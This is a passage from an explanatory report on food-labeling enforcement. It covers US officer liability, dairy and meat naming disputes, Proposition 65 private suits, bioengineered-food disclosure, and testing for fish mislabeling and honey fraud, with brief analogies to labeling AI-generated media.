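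Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that Congress had never clearly said it wanted to punish officers who had done nothing wrong. The majority declined to say which employees count as responsible, leaving that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries, so a manager reading the decision in 1943 could not have known exactly who could be held liable.

The US Supreme Court clarified the duty in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the FDA wrote to him about signs of rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse and found mouse droppings and a rodent-chewed hole in a bale of lime Jello. When they returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but some food was still contaminated.

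Acme pleaded guilty to five counts. Park went to trial and said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him, and the trial court fined him $50 on each count, or $250 in total. An appeals court reversed the conviction, but the Supreme Court reinstated it. The Court held that managers with enough authority must look for violations, fix them, and set up systems that prevent them. The Philadelphia letter mattered because it had warned Park that his system was failing.

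Liability is not quite strict, because a manager can argue that they were "powerless" to prevent the violation, and prosecutors must then prove otherwise beyond reasonable doubt. Justice Stewart, who dissented, thought the majority was describing negligence. He agreed with that standard but objected that the trial judge had never explained it to the jury. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit criminal liability to willful or grossly negligent violations, but the change was dropped in negotiations with the House.

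Park's case concerned dirt, but the same penalties cover misbranding, so prosecutors could charge Michelle Myrter as a "responsible corporate officer" in the Pennsylvania cheese case.

Such prosecutions are uncommon. The food-safety lawyer Bill Marler, in *why would you ever risk being a Food Company CEO?*, describes Park as a "seldom used" case. The statute, as published on govinfo, also lets officials settle minor violations with a written warning if that serves the public interest. The threat of prosecution may still influence managers, since a criminal record harms an executive far more than a $250 fine. This effect is hard to measure because court records don't show the violations that managers prevented.

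### How a signed guaranty moves the risk

Strict liability would be harsh on a grocer who sells thousands of packaged foods and can test almost none of them. The 1938 act deals with this through a guaranty clause, which works in four steps:

1. The supplier signs a statement, with its name and address, that the food is neither adulterated nor misbranded.
2. The grocer buys the food in good faith and keeps the statement.
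3. If the label turns out to be false, the grocer can produce the statement and escape the act's basic criminal penalties.
4. The government can then prosecute the supplier for the guaranty itself. Giving a false one is a separate offense, as the US Supreme Court noted in *United States v. Walsh* (1947).

The clause gives shops a good reason to refuse goods from a supplier that won't sign. It also puts the risk on the company best placed to know what is in the package. A C2PA record is also signed, but an AI company that signs one doesn't become responsible for a platform's missing label.

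The guaranty protects a seller only if the person who signs it resides in the United States, so an importer can't pass the risk to a foreign factory. It doesn't protect a seller who intends to deceive, and it doesn't stop the government from seizing the food. *Dotterweich* also left open what happens when a wholesaler holds a guaranty but puts its own label on the product.

### Almond drinks and the cow

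In 2018 the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, said that "an almond doesn't lactate" (Morrison Foerster, 2023). His remark suggested that the agency might start enforcing its milk standard against plant drinks. In February 2023 it published draft guidance instead.

The draft accepts names such as "almond milk" and "soy milk" if the label clearly identifies the plant. Nixon Peabody (2025), a law firm, reads this as a sign that the FDA does not consider such names misleading. The agency was mainly concerned about nutrition, because a shopper may know that an almond drink contains no cow's milk and still assume that it has as much protein or calcium. The draft therefore recommends but does not require that companies state how their product compares nutritionally with dairy milk. In January 2025 the agency added a second draft on plant-based versions of other animal foods, such as eggs, cheese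 and meat (FDA (2025)). That draft is still the latest item on the agency's topic page, *Plant-Based Milk and Animal Food Alternatives*.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), the National Milk Producers Federation welcomed the FDA's nutrition advice but complained that the FDA was letting plant drinks violate the agency's own standard. The Good Food Institute, which promotes plant-based products, was glad the agency recognized that buyers know the difference, but asked why companies should then have to compare nutrients at all.

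The dairy producers have the simpler legal argument, because the standard defines milk as coming from cows and an almond drink contains nothing from a cow. The counterargument is that the standard applies only to a food that purports to be milk, and a carton marked "almond milk" purports to be something else. A court could reasonably accept either argument. The dairy industry has also backed the DAIRY PRIDE Act, a bill that would ban dairy words on all non-dairy products, which suggests that the industry doesn't expect the FDA to act under current law.

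Other standards had even less effect. In July 2025 the FDA announced plans to revoke 52 of them. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said many had "outlived their usefulness" and might hold back innovation (FDA). Morrison Foerster's *FDA Targets 52 "Obsolete" Food Standards of Identity for Revocation* explains that only 11 were in a final rule. The other 41, including 18 for dairy products, were proposals, though some early reports treated all 52 as gone. The 11 in the final rule covered canned fruit and vegetables, including fruit sweetened with saccharin. The FDA had found no products on sale under any of these 11 and concluded that revoking them would bring "zero benefits and zero costs", according to DairyReporter's *FDA to scrap 'obsolete' food standards to boost transparency* (2025).

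### Tofu butter and a slogan about milk

European law also reserves "milk" for what comes from milking animals, and names such as "butter", "cheese" and "cream" for products made from it. The European rule has had much more effect than the American one. TofuTown, a German company, sold plant-based foods under names such as "Tofubutter" and "Veggie Cheese". The Verband Sozialer Wettbewerb, an association that brings unfair-competition cases, sued it in Germany. TofuTown replied that its labels always named the plant and that buyers understood such names.

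In June 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the company in *TofuTown* (C-422/16). A purely plant-based food may not use a reserved dairy name, even with an explanation such as "tofu" beside it, unless the name is on an official list of exceptions. Peanut butter and coconut milk are on the list, but tofu butter is not. The association didn't have to show that any shopper had mistaken tofu for butter.

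Britain kept this rule when it left the EU, and its courts have since applied it to a slogan. The Swedish oat-drink company Oatly registered "POST MILK GENERATION" as a British trademark in April 2021, for oat-based food and drink and for T-shirts. *The UK Supreme Court's Decision in Dairy UK Ltd v Oatly AB* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Dairy UK, the dairy industry's trade association, asked the trademark office to cancel it that November. The trademark office sided with Dairy UK, the High Court with Oatly, and the Court of Appeal with Dairy UK again (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

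On February 11, 2026, the UK Supreme Court dismissed Oatly's final appeal over its trademarked slogan. The milk naming rule covers any "designation" of milk, and the judges read that word broadly enough to include a slogan (UK Human Rights Blog's *Do oat stalks have udders* (2026)). The rule exempts words that clearly describe a characteristic quality of the product, which might have covered a phrase meaning "milk-free", but the judges found the slogan too vague because it left unclear whether the product contained no milk or only a little (UK Supreme Court's *Dairy UK Ltd (Respondent) v Oatly AB (Appellant)* (2026)). Oatly may keep the trademark for T-shirts (Simmons & Simmons' *Spilt Milk* (2026)).

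Probably few people bought an oat drink with that slogan because they thought it was cow's milk. Dairy UK still pursued the case for more than four years, presumably because its members sell a competing product. Hill Dickinson's *Supreme Court confirms Oatly's 'POST MILK GENERATION' trademark is invalid* (2026) predicts that trade bodies will bring more such challenges.

### "Steak" reserved, "burger" still in dispute

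Meat names had no comparable protection in the EU until 2026. France tried on its own to restrict their use for plant-based foods, but the Court of Justice ruled in *Protéines France* that a member state can't simply ban customary or descriptive names that the law has not defined. NOVA Consumer Lab's *The Naming of Meat Alternatives under EU Food Law* describes how the EU then reserved some of these names.

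In October 2025 the European Parliament voted to reserve "burger" and "sausage", among other words, for meat. Negotiators dropped both in March 2026, and Parliament approved the compromise in June by 560 votes to 75, with 25 abstentions (European Parliament, *Final approval of new measures to support farmers*, 2026). The resulting law reserves "meat" and 31 other terms, including "beef", "chicken", "bacon", "steak" and "liver". A company will have to rename a "plant-based steak" but can keep selling a "veggie burger". Companies also can't use the reserved terms for cell-cultured meat. The ban applies from August 19, 2029, and companies may sell existing stock for up to three more years.

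The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives two kinds of reason: buyers need clear information, especially if they want the nutrients they associate with meat, and livestock farming matters to the EU economy and faces global competition. Céline Imart, the French member who proposed the restrictions, called the deal "an undeniable success for our livestock farmers", according to Food Industry Network's *EU agrees ban on dozens of meaty names for plant-based foods*. The consumer argument seems weak for a product with "plant-based" on the front of the package. As with margarine, lawmakers were protecting a trade as well as buyers.

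The law may also be open to challenge. NOVA Consumer Lab points out that the law reserves words such as "steak" without defining the foods, and that the EU's existing procedure for approving novel foods could settle the name of each cell-grown product individually.

The compromise on "burger" may not last. In *Terms including 'burger' and 'sausage' could be added to EU naming ban*, Bambridge-Sutton (2026) reported in August that new proposals would reserve "burger", "hamburger", "sausage" and "nugget" after all, and add "meatball" and "rabbit". They would also bar the reserved names from products that mix meat with plants. Parliament's agriculture committee was due to vote in December 2026.

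### Why parmesan led to a prosecution and almond milk did not

| Case | Risk to health | Were buyers misled? | Who brought the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo Pharmacal's drugs | Possibly serious | Yes, the labels were false | US government |
| Acme's warehouse | Yes | They couldn't see the contamination | US government |
| Pennsylvania parmesan | Probably low | Yes | US government |
| Almond "milk" | Low for most people | Not about the source, perhaps about nutrition | Not the FDA |
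| TofuTown's "Tofubutter" | Low | The association didn't have to show it | Competition association |
| Oatly's slogan | None apparent | Dairy UK didn't have to show it | Dairy trade association |

Health risk explains much of what the FDA does with its limited staff. An inspector who spends a week on rodents in a food warehouse probably prevents more harm than one who spends it on almond milk labels. But health can't be the whole explanation, because Swiss cheese in a parmesan package is unlikely to make anyone ill.

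The cheese and milk cases differ more clearly in whether buyers were deceived. Buyers of the Pennsylvania cheese couldn't tell that it wasn't real parmesan, whereas buyers of almond milk can tell from the word "almond" where the drink comes from. An unlabeled AI-made news video is closer to the cheese case, because viewers may not be able to tell how it was made.

Even so, a clear breach of a US standard can go unpunished for years if the FDA has other priorities. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review the agency's decision not to enforce the act. By contrast, the European Commission could take Denmark to court for letting its dairies export "feta".

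Private parties in the United States have few ways to act when the FDA does not enforce its labeling rules. Only the federal government can bring most cases under the 1938 act. States may sue over some labeling rules, including standards of identity, but they must notify the FDA first. Competitors can sue under the separate federal law on false advertising, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), a dispute over a juice label. A dairy that did so would have to show that "almond milk" misleads buyers, and the FDA has sided with the makers of plant drinks on that point. The dairy would have no equivalent of the route Dairy UK used, or of the private suits that California allows under Proposition 65, its law on warnings about toxic chemicals.

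## Proposition 65 and the bioengineered-food label: disclosure with and without private suits

In California, a private citizen can sue a company for failing to warn that its granola contains lead. Someone who notices that a snack lacks the required word "bioengineered" can only complain to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which cannot fine the company. Both laws impose burdensome labels, but only California's rewards outsiders for finding sellers who omit them.

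### How a private citizen enforces Proposition 65

California voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. The state lists about 900 chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. Businesses with ten or more employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to one, unless the exposure is very low. OEHHA, the state agency that runs the program, gives the limits in *Proposition 65 in Plain Language*. For a carcinogen, 70 years of exposure may add no more than a 1-in-100,000 chance of cancer. For a chemical that harms reproduction, the limit is a thousandth of the level at which studies found no effect.

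The current enforcement rules, in CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026), take a private case through four steps:

1. The private enforcer sends a notice to the company, the Attorney General and local prosecutors. It includes a certificate stating that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the evidence and that the case has merit.
2. The enforcer waits 60 days. A prosecutor can take over the case in that time, and the Attorney General can tell both sides that it has no merit.
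3. If no prosecutor acts, the enforcer can sue. A court can order the company to stop and can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per day for each violation.
4. If the two sides settle the suit, a judge must approve the terms, including the lawyers' fees.

Private enforcers don't need to have been harmed to sue under Proposition 65. They keep 25 percent of the penalty and the state gets the rest, according to LegalFix's *Section 25249.12*.

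The company also has to prove the most difficult point, that the exposure was low enough to need no warning (FindLaw, *California Code, Health and Safety Code*). An enforcer can start with a laboratory report showing lead, while the company may have to pay experts to estimate how much lead its customers take in. According to OEHHA's *Businesses and Proposition 65*, the agency has set just over 300 "safe harbor" levels, below which no warning is necessary. For many other chemicals, companies have to calculate their own.

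A single violation that lasted a year could in theory cost $912,500. In setting the penalty, judges must consider how serious the violation was, whether the company acted in good faith and how the penalty would affect the business. Retailers that first learn of the problem from the notice get some protection, because they have five business days to add a warning or stop selling the product (OEHHA, *Guidance for Small Businesses That Receive a 60-Day Notice*, 2025).

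### Notices, settlements and lawyers' fees

Bureau Veritas, a product-testing company, counted 517 notices over metals in the first quarter of 2025 and reported that they made up 50 percent of all notices, which implies a total of about 1,030. The same calculation gives rough totals for the other quarters and for settlements.

| Quarter of 2025 | Notices (estimate) | Settlements and judgments (estimate) |
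|---|---|---|
| First | 1,030 | 330 |
| Second | 1,120 | 420 |
| Third | 1,780 | 490 |
| Fourth | No estimate | 540 |

Enforcers therefore sent about 3,900 notices in nine months, and about 1,800 cases ended in a settlement or judgment over the year. Keller and Heckman's *December 2025 Bounty Hunter Plaintiff Claims* counts another 404 new and amended notices in December. The pace has not slowed. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) reports over 2,600 notices by July 2026. According to Bureau Veritas' *CA Proposition 65* (2026), food and dietary supplements accounted for 49 percent of settlements and judgments in the last quarter of 2025, and most of the metal cases concerned lead.

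No recent official figure seems to exist for how settlement money is split between penalties and lawyers. The California Attorney General's *Annual Settlement Reports* page lists yearly summaries only through 2019. Individual cases suggest that lawyers get a large share. In a seafood case settled by the Attorney General, one company paid $30,000 in penalties and $35,000 in fees over nine products, according to JD Supra's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead*. In a private case, according to LexBlog, the Attorney General told a court that one plaintiff's lawyers had sent well over 300 notices about lead since 2020 and had collected at least $7,079,750 in fees and costs.

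The 25 percent rule helps explain this. Suppose a company agrees to pay a total of S, and a is the share of it that the settlement calls lawyers' fees. The enforcer and its lawyers then receive

a × S + 0.25 × (1 − a) × S = (0.25 + 0.75a) × S

If a company settles a Proposition 65 suit for $40,000 and half of it counts as legal fees, the private plaintiff and their lawyers receive $25,000 and the state receives $15,000, because the state gets three quarters of whatever isn't fees. If 90 percent counts as fees, they receive $37,000 and the state $3,000. The company pays the same amount either way, so it has little reason to object to a larger share for fees.

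Many enforcers would rather settle than go to trial. In one notice, the lawyer Wilhite offered to resolve the claim without "costly and protracted litigation" but warned that the client was ready to sue if the company had not settled by November 24, 2025. A company may pay even if it thinks it could win, because proving that an exposure is low can cost more than settling.

Some settlements have done nothing for the public. California State Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026), an analysis of a bill to tighten the rules, describes several that the Attorney General opposed. A court still approved one with Bumble Bee Foods that allowed mercury exposure to rise without any warning to consumers. Another, over benzene from propane tanks, provided for warnings that would never have reached the people using the gas.

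The bill became law in September 2026. Judges must now find that a settlement serves the public interest, and they can presume that it does if the company reduces the exposure or adds a missing warning. They can also approve the other terms while they review the fees. Previously, a successful objection to the fees delayed the rest of the settlement, including the warning.

### Warnings in parking garages and on Bibles

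The Los Angeles Times' *California’s warning labels about chemicals have actually cut the toxins* (2024) mentions warnings in parking garages and theme parks, and on cat litter and vinyl-covered Bibles. Companies have good reason to put them everywhere, because a missing warning can bring a lawsuit and an unnecessary one usually brings no penalty. The California Chamber of Commerce advised members in *New Proposition 65 Regulations Take Effect August 30* (2018) that a warning was the best way to protect themselves from claims. OEHHA discourages unnecessary warnings, but a company that follows this advice risks omitting one that is required.

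People learn little from a warning they see on almost everything. Since 2018, warnings on consumer products have had to name at least one chemical and link to a state website. This makes each warning more informative but doesn't reduce the number of warnings.

Courts have also struck down some warnings as compelled speech. In 2020 a federal judge blocked the cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because the claim was too controversial for the state to force on sellers. In 2025 another federal court barred both the Attorney General and private enforcers from requiring warnings about acrylamide in food, citing the lack of scientific consensus. LexBlog reports that the state appealed that June. A year later, the Attorney General agreed to a judgment against the state over warnings about diethanolamine, an ingredient in some cosmetics.

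These rulings concern disputed health claims, so they are a weaker objection to a label that only says how a picture was made. They also show a weakness in a long list of automatic warnings, because the state must be able to defend each one, and private enforcers may have collected money over a warning for years before a court rules on it.

### Companies that changed the product

The best argument for Proposition 65 is that many companies removed chemicals to avoid printing the warning. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) summarizes 32 interviews with business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. In 78 percent of them, the interviewee said the law had led businesses to reformulate products. Among manufacturers, 63 percent said it had also changed products they sold outside California. These are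 companies' own accounts, and companies may want to appear careful, but the accounts fit their incentives, since few brands want the word "cancer" on the package.

Measurements of chemicals in people's bodies give more mixed support. Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, examined 37 chemicals in blood and urine samples from a national health survey. Levels generally fell over time whether or not California had listed the chemical, so the law can't explain all of the decline. The median level of bisphenol A (BPA), used in plastics, fell by 15 percent after its listing. Over the same period, the level of bisphenol S (BPS), a close relative that was not listed, rose by 20 percent, apparently because manufacturers had substituted it for BPA.

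Something similar happened with plastic softeners. Environmental Health News' *Stricter toxic chemical rules reduce Californians' exposures* reports that DEHP levels in Californians' bodies fell after the state listed the chemical in 2003, while levels of a similar chemical, DiNP, rose. DiNP levels fell too after California listed it in 2013. The state has since listed BPS, which accounted for nearly a fifth of all notices in 2025, many of them over receipt paper. Two enforcers have sued hundreds of companies over BPS, according to LexBlog's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026).

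Much of this research comes from people close to the law. Silent Spring Institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* discloses that money from Proposition 65 settlements helped pay for the blood and urine study. Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, call their article "intentionally lopsided" because it describes the law's benefits without weighing its costs. Polsky had litigated Proposition 65 cases for the state. The blood and urine study still reported results unfavorable to the law, including the rise in BPS.

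### The bioengineered-food standard

Congress passed the federal law on disclosing bioengineered food in 2016, USDA wrote the rules in 2018, and companies have had to comply since January 1, 2022. Bioengineered food contains genetic material modified in a laboratory in ways that ordinary breeding could not achieve. The *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (Federal Register, 2018) lets companies disclose this with words, a symbol, a digital link such as a QR code, or a text-message service.

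The law, as published on govinfo, expressly denies USDA the power to recall food over a missing disclosure. USDA's *BE Frequently Asked Questions* says the department can't impose civil penalties either. It can examine a company's records, offer a hearing and publish a summary of its findings. Bad publicity is therefore the only federal sanction. States may adopt identical rules with their own penalties, but FoodNavigator-USA's *Bioengineered food labeling* (2022) reported that in September 2022 USDA didn't know of any that had.

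A USDA investigation usually starts with a complaint. The agency's *How to File a Complaint on the National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* asks for the shop's address, the production codes, the ingredient list and pictures of every side of the package. None of these shows whether the soybeans in a product came from modified seed. The company's records might, but only USDA can demand them, and it first decides whether the complaint gives reasonable grounds to investigate.

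IPM Newsroom's *GMO food labeling has been required in the U.S. for a year* reports that USDA received 11 complaints in the first year and closed six of them. Private enforcers of Proposition 65 sent more than 11 notices on an average day in 2025. The low number of federal complaints suggests that a company that left off the disclosure had little to fear. It doesn't show that companies broke the rule, because many may have complied and few shoppers may have cared.

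Many foods are also exempt. The consultancy Lumanity lists certified organic food, pet food and some food from animals. The broadest exemption covered refined foods, such as sugar and vegetable oil, in which tests could no longer detect modified genetic material. A coalition of retailers and consumer groups sued USDA over the rules in 2020, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Provisions of USDA’s Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule*.

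On October 31, 2025, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled largely in the coalition's favor. It held that USDA could not treat "undetectable" as "absent", since a better test might find what an older one missed. It also told the lower court to strike down the QR-code and text-message options, but it let USDA keep the word "bioengineered" (summarized in FDLI's *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*). The effect on refined foods may be limited. Covington's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025) explains that USDA can separately set a minimum amount and could base it on what tests can detect.

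The old rules stay in force until the lower court issues its orders and USDA writes new rules, according to Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025). Private groups were able to challenge the rules, but the ruling gave them no way to make a particular company comply.

### One snack bar under both laws

In an invented example, a company with 50 employees sells a chocolate bar made with soy flour. The cocoa contains enough lead to require a Proposition 65 warning. The soy is probably bioengineered, since 94 percent of US soy is, according to Food Engineering's *Are you ready for USDA’s “Bioengineered Food” labeling rule?* (2021). Tests can detect the modified material in the flour.

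The company compares the yearly cost of each choice. It expects a 25 percent chance of a Proposition 65 case, which would cost $80,000, including its own legal fees. For the federal label, it expects a 1 percent chance that USDA publishes a finding against it, which would cost $100,000 in lost sales.

| Choice | Lead warning | Bioengineered disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Add the label | $60,000 in lost profit | $10,000 in lost profit |
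| Change the ingredient | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Say nothing | 25% × $80,000 = $20,000 | 1% × $100,000 = $1,000 |
| Cheapest | Buy cleaner cocoa | Say nothing |

If the chance of a Proposition 65 case fell below about 19 percent, saying nothing would become the cheapest choice there too. The same comparison explains why parking garages post warning signs. Owners can't easily remove exhaust fumes, but a sign costs very little and drives away hardly any customers.

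Many real companies would disclose the soy anyway, because their lawyers tell them to follow the law and they also have contracts with retailers. A company that cares only about profit would disclose it only if a published finding would cost the company at least $1 million.

### What a private right to sue buys and what it costs

When a labeling rule burdens the companies that must follow it, violations usually go undetected, and private suits provide a way to find them. An enforcer who can recover legal fees has a reason to test hundreds of products, and taxpayers don't pay for the tests. California chose not to allow such suits under its AI Transparency Act. Missing AI labels would be a good target for private enforcers because they are easy to find. Indicator found hundreds by posting files it had made itself.

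However, a right to sue has little effect without a financial incentive to use it. If Congress let shoppers sue over the bioengineered label but provided no penalties or legal fees, few lawyers would take a case. The two food laws differ in both the right to sue and the financial incentive, so the gap between 11 complaints and thousands of notices can't be attributed to the right to sue alone.

The drawbacks of private suits are wasteful settlements and unnecessary warnings. The unnecessary warnings come largely from making the defendant prove that no warning was needed, and a law could allow private suits without that rule. If a platform had to prove that each unlabeled video was not AI-made, it would probably label almost everything. If the plaintiff instead had to show that the platform ignored a readable mark in the file, the platform could protect itself by reading the marks.

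Proposition 65's main benefit is that a company can honestly avoid the warning by fixing its product, as when a snack company takes the lead out of its chocolate. This would be harder to reproduce with AI labels, because the maker of an AI video can't take the AI out. Private enforcers would also have little reason to pursue an anonymous uploader with no money, so they would mostly sue AI companies and platforms.

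## Honey, fish and organic grain: names that inspectors cannot check by looking

A private enforcer of Proposition 65 can have a laboratory measure the lead in a chocolate bar. Laboratory tests are just as useful for catching a shop that sells one fish under another's name. With honey, they can often only raise a suspicion, and no test can prove that a farmer grew corn organically. The false products look like the genuine ones, so the chance of catching a cheat depends on the test or, where none exists, on the paperwork.

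### DNA tests for fish

Fish are much harder to tell apart without their heads, skin and fins. DNA barcoding can still identify them by reading a short stretch of DNA that differs between species but hardly varies within one.

1. A researcher buys a piece of fish and preserves a little of the flesh in alcohol.
2. A laboratory extracts the DNA, makes many copies of the chosen stretch and reads its sequence.
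3. Software compares the sequence with a library of sequences from fish that experts have identified.
4. The researcher checks whether that species may carry the name on the label.

The test usually gives a clear answer, because a fillet sold as cod either comes from a cod or doesn't, but it can't show who switched the name. A fishmonger may have sold the wrong fish in good faith because a wholesaler had mislabeled it.

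Mariani and colleagues (2015), in *Low mislabeling rates indicate marked improvements in European seafood market operations*, reported what was then the largest multi-country survey of fish mislabeling. Nutrition Insight's *Fish fraud on the decrease* says the researchers bought fresh, frozen and tinned fish from supermarkets, markets and fishmongers in 19 European cities in 2013 and 2014. Of the 1,563 samples, 77 (4.9 percent) had the wrong name. Anchovy was mislabeled most often, at around 15 percent. Mariani told FoodNavigator in *The tide turns* that a rate below 5 percent is "almost expected by chance due to human error".

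Restaurants did much worse than shops. *DNA barcoding revealing mislabeling of seafood in European mass caterings* found that 26 percent of 283 samples from 180 restaurants and other caterers in 23 countries had the wrong name. Close to half of the outlets sampled in Spain, Iceland, Finland and Germany sold mislabeled fish, compared with none in Sweden, Switzerland or Slovakia. Those national differences could easily be luck, because the study covered only about eight outlets per country, but the difference between shops and restaurants is too large to be luck.

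Pooling the two studies would give a rate of about 8 percent, which matches neither the shop rate nor the restaurant rate. Any average across fish studies has this problem, because it depends on how many researchers went to restaurants and which species they ordered.

### Why shops improved

Mariani and colleagues argued that legislation, governance and outreach had reduced fish mislabeling from the levels found around 2010. FoodNavigator credited media pressure, new labeling rules and action by the industry. Neither used a comparison group to support its explanation. Part of the fall may not be real, because many other studies looked at particular species or types of outlet, and researchers who pick fish they already suspect will find more fraud than a broad survey does.

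The EU's current rules on fish labels applied only from December 2014, so they can explain little about samples from 2013 and 2014 unless companies changed their labels early. The duty to trace each batch of fish through the supply chain had applied since 2011, so its timing fits better.

Publicity and the threat of DNA tests may have helped, but they can't easily explain why restaurants did so much worse than shops, since a journalist can test a restaurant meal as easily as a supermarket fillet. The law, however, treats shops and restaurants differently. Shops must display the species, and suppliers must tell restaurants what they are delivering, but EU law doesn't make restaurants pass that information on to diners. The information can therefore stop at the restaurant, much as the label on a tub of margarine didn't reach the people served from it.

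Supermarkets also have more to lose, because one bad test result can damage the reputation of every store in a chain. A chain that sells thousands of identical packs under its own brand can afford to test a batch, while a restaurant buys only a few kilograms at a time. Traceability and reputation together seem the best explanation of the gap, though these studies can't separate their effects.

### What "suspected" means for honey

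In the EU, a product sold as honey must come from bees and contain nothing else. Dishonest sellers dilute it with sugar syrup. The European Commission's *Questions and answers surrounding Honey adulteration* (2023) gives an average price of €2.17 a kilogram for imported honey in 2021, against €0.40 to €0.60 for rice syrup. An importer who replaced 30 percent of a 20-tonne shipment with syrup at €0.50 a kilogram would save about €10,000.

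Between late 2021 and early 2022, authorities in 15 EU countries, Norway and Switzerland sampled 320 imported consignments of honey, mostly at border posts. Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues tested the samples for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and classified 147 of them, or 46 percent, as suspicious (*EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector*, 2023).

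| Declared origin | Samples | Suspicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89 | 66 | 74% |
| Turkey | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| All other countries | 206 | 57 | 28% |
| Total | 320 | 147 | 46% |

The British figure is probably weak evidence about British beekeepers, because trade records suggest that the honey came from other countries and only passed through Britain.

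A sample counted as suspicious if it failed any one of several tests. In some, the laboratory looked for substances that syrup can leave behind, such as long sugar chains from incompletely broken-down starch. In others, it compared the carbon in the honey's different sugars and protein. These methods can detect signs of syrup but not measure how much was added, so the 46 percent is a share of consignments and can't be converted into tonnes of fake honey. The methods were also outside the laboratory's formal accreditation, so a national authority that wanted to punish an importer might have to test the honey again.

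The tests could also flag genuine honey. The carbon test makes ten comparisons, with limits based on 451 genuine honeys. If each comparison wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of genuine honeys, independently of the others, about 3 percent would fail at least one. The researchers widened the limits to allow for measurement error, so this test alone should rarely flag genuine honey. That reasoning doesn't cover the tests for leftover substances, which flagged samples most often. But 44 percent of the suspicious samples contained two to five of those substances. Those samples alone number about 65, or one in five of all the honeys tested.

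### How adulterators stayed ahead of the tests

Official laboratories had long relied on a simpler carbon test. Maize and sugar cane take up carbon differently from most of the flowers that bees visit, so their syrup changes the ratio of heavy to light carbon in the honey. Rice, wheat and sugar beet take up carbon the same way those flowers do, so their syrup is much harder to detect. The old test did not help Ždiniaková and colleagues find the suspicious samples among the imported honey, and they concluded that adulterators had switched syrups.

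This also makes it hard to say whether honey fraud has grown. About 14 percent of samples were suspicious in an earlier round of checks in 2015–17, but the newer methods could detect more, which may explain much of the rise. The earlier checks showed that the problem wasn't confined to imports, since about a fifth of honeys labeled as EU blends were suspicious, according to the European Commission.

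Some sellers used laboratories to help them hide added syrup. Investigators from the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, searched computers and phone records and found exporters and importers working together. These traders regularly sent trial blends to accredited laboratories and adjusted the syrup until customers and officials were unlikely to notice it. They also forged documents to hide where the honey came from.

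By March 2023 the authorities had investigated 44 companies and punished seven over added sugar. Most national authorities had used only their official laboratory methods, which the Commission described as "lagging behind" and not sensitive enough to detect low or intermediate amounts of syrup. Searches of offices and phones worked better, but they take far more staff than a laboratory test. The Commission concluded that some of the suspicious honey was still on the market.

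### The honey rules of 2024

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1438* (2024) gives the European Commission until June 2028 to adopt official methods for detecting adulterated honey, and until June 2029 to set rules for tracing honey from the beekeeper or importer to the shopper. Official methods should make it easier to defend a penalty in court. Adulterators will also know which tests they have to evade, so the Commission will have to keep updating the methods.

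The labeling change came sooner. Packers could previously write "blend of EU and non-EU honeys", which covers almost any honey in the world. Since June 14, 2026, they have had to list each country of origin and its percentage on the front of the jar, according to the Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *New EU labelling rules for honey* (2026). Member states may let packers leave out the smaller percentages when a blend comes from more than four countries. Ingredients Network's *EU Breakfast Directive* notes that companies may sell off jars they labeled under the old rules.

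The Irish Times' *Irish honey, Chinese bees* (2026) shows what shoppers can learn from a list of origin countries. Boyne Valley packs its "Pure & Natural" blend in County Louth, but the honey comes entirely from China, Spain and Argentina. Listing those countries on the label is a burden for a brand like that.

The percentages come from the packer's own traceability documents, with a tolerance of 5 percent for each country. Labels from honest packers will now be much more informative, but a packer with forged documents can still print false percentages. Pollen provides an independent check because it can show which plants, and therefore which regions, the honey came from, but some traders filter it out, much as people strip the metadata from a picture. The directive abolishes the legal category of "filtered honey", and the Commission must set criteria by June 2029 for checking that nobody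 has removed the pollen.

### Organic grain and the Constant fraud

A laboratory may find pesticide on grain that a farmer sprayed, but a clean result doesn't prove the grain is organic. The farmer may have sprayed early in the season or used synthetic fertilizer, which leaves no dependable trace. When the product shows no evidence of how it was grown, enforcement depends on records that each business keeps as the goods change hands. Provenance metadata is a similar kind of record for pictures.

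In the United States, a farm that wants to sell grain as organic hires a certifying agent, a private company or state agency accredited by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The farm submits a plan of its methods, an inspector visits at least once a year, and the agent issues a certificate. The certificate covers the farm's operation, not any particular truckload, so a farmer with a genuine certificate can use it to sell somebody else's grain as organic.

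Randy Constant, a farmer and grain broker from Missouri, sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017, over 90 percent of it falsely labeled as organic, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*. The sales came to at least $142 million. He told customers that he had grown the grain on his certified fields in Nebraska and Missouri, but he bought ordinary grain from other farmers, sprayed certified fields with banned chemicals, and mixed organic grain with conventional. Most of the money came from reselling the grain he bought, according to the department's *Chillicothe man pleads guilty* (2020).

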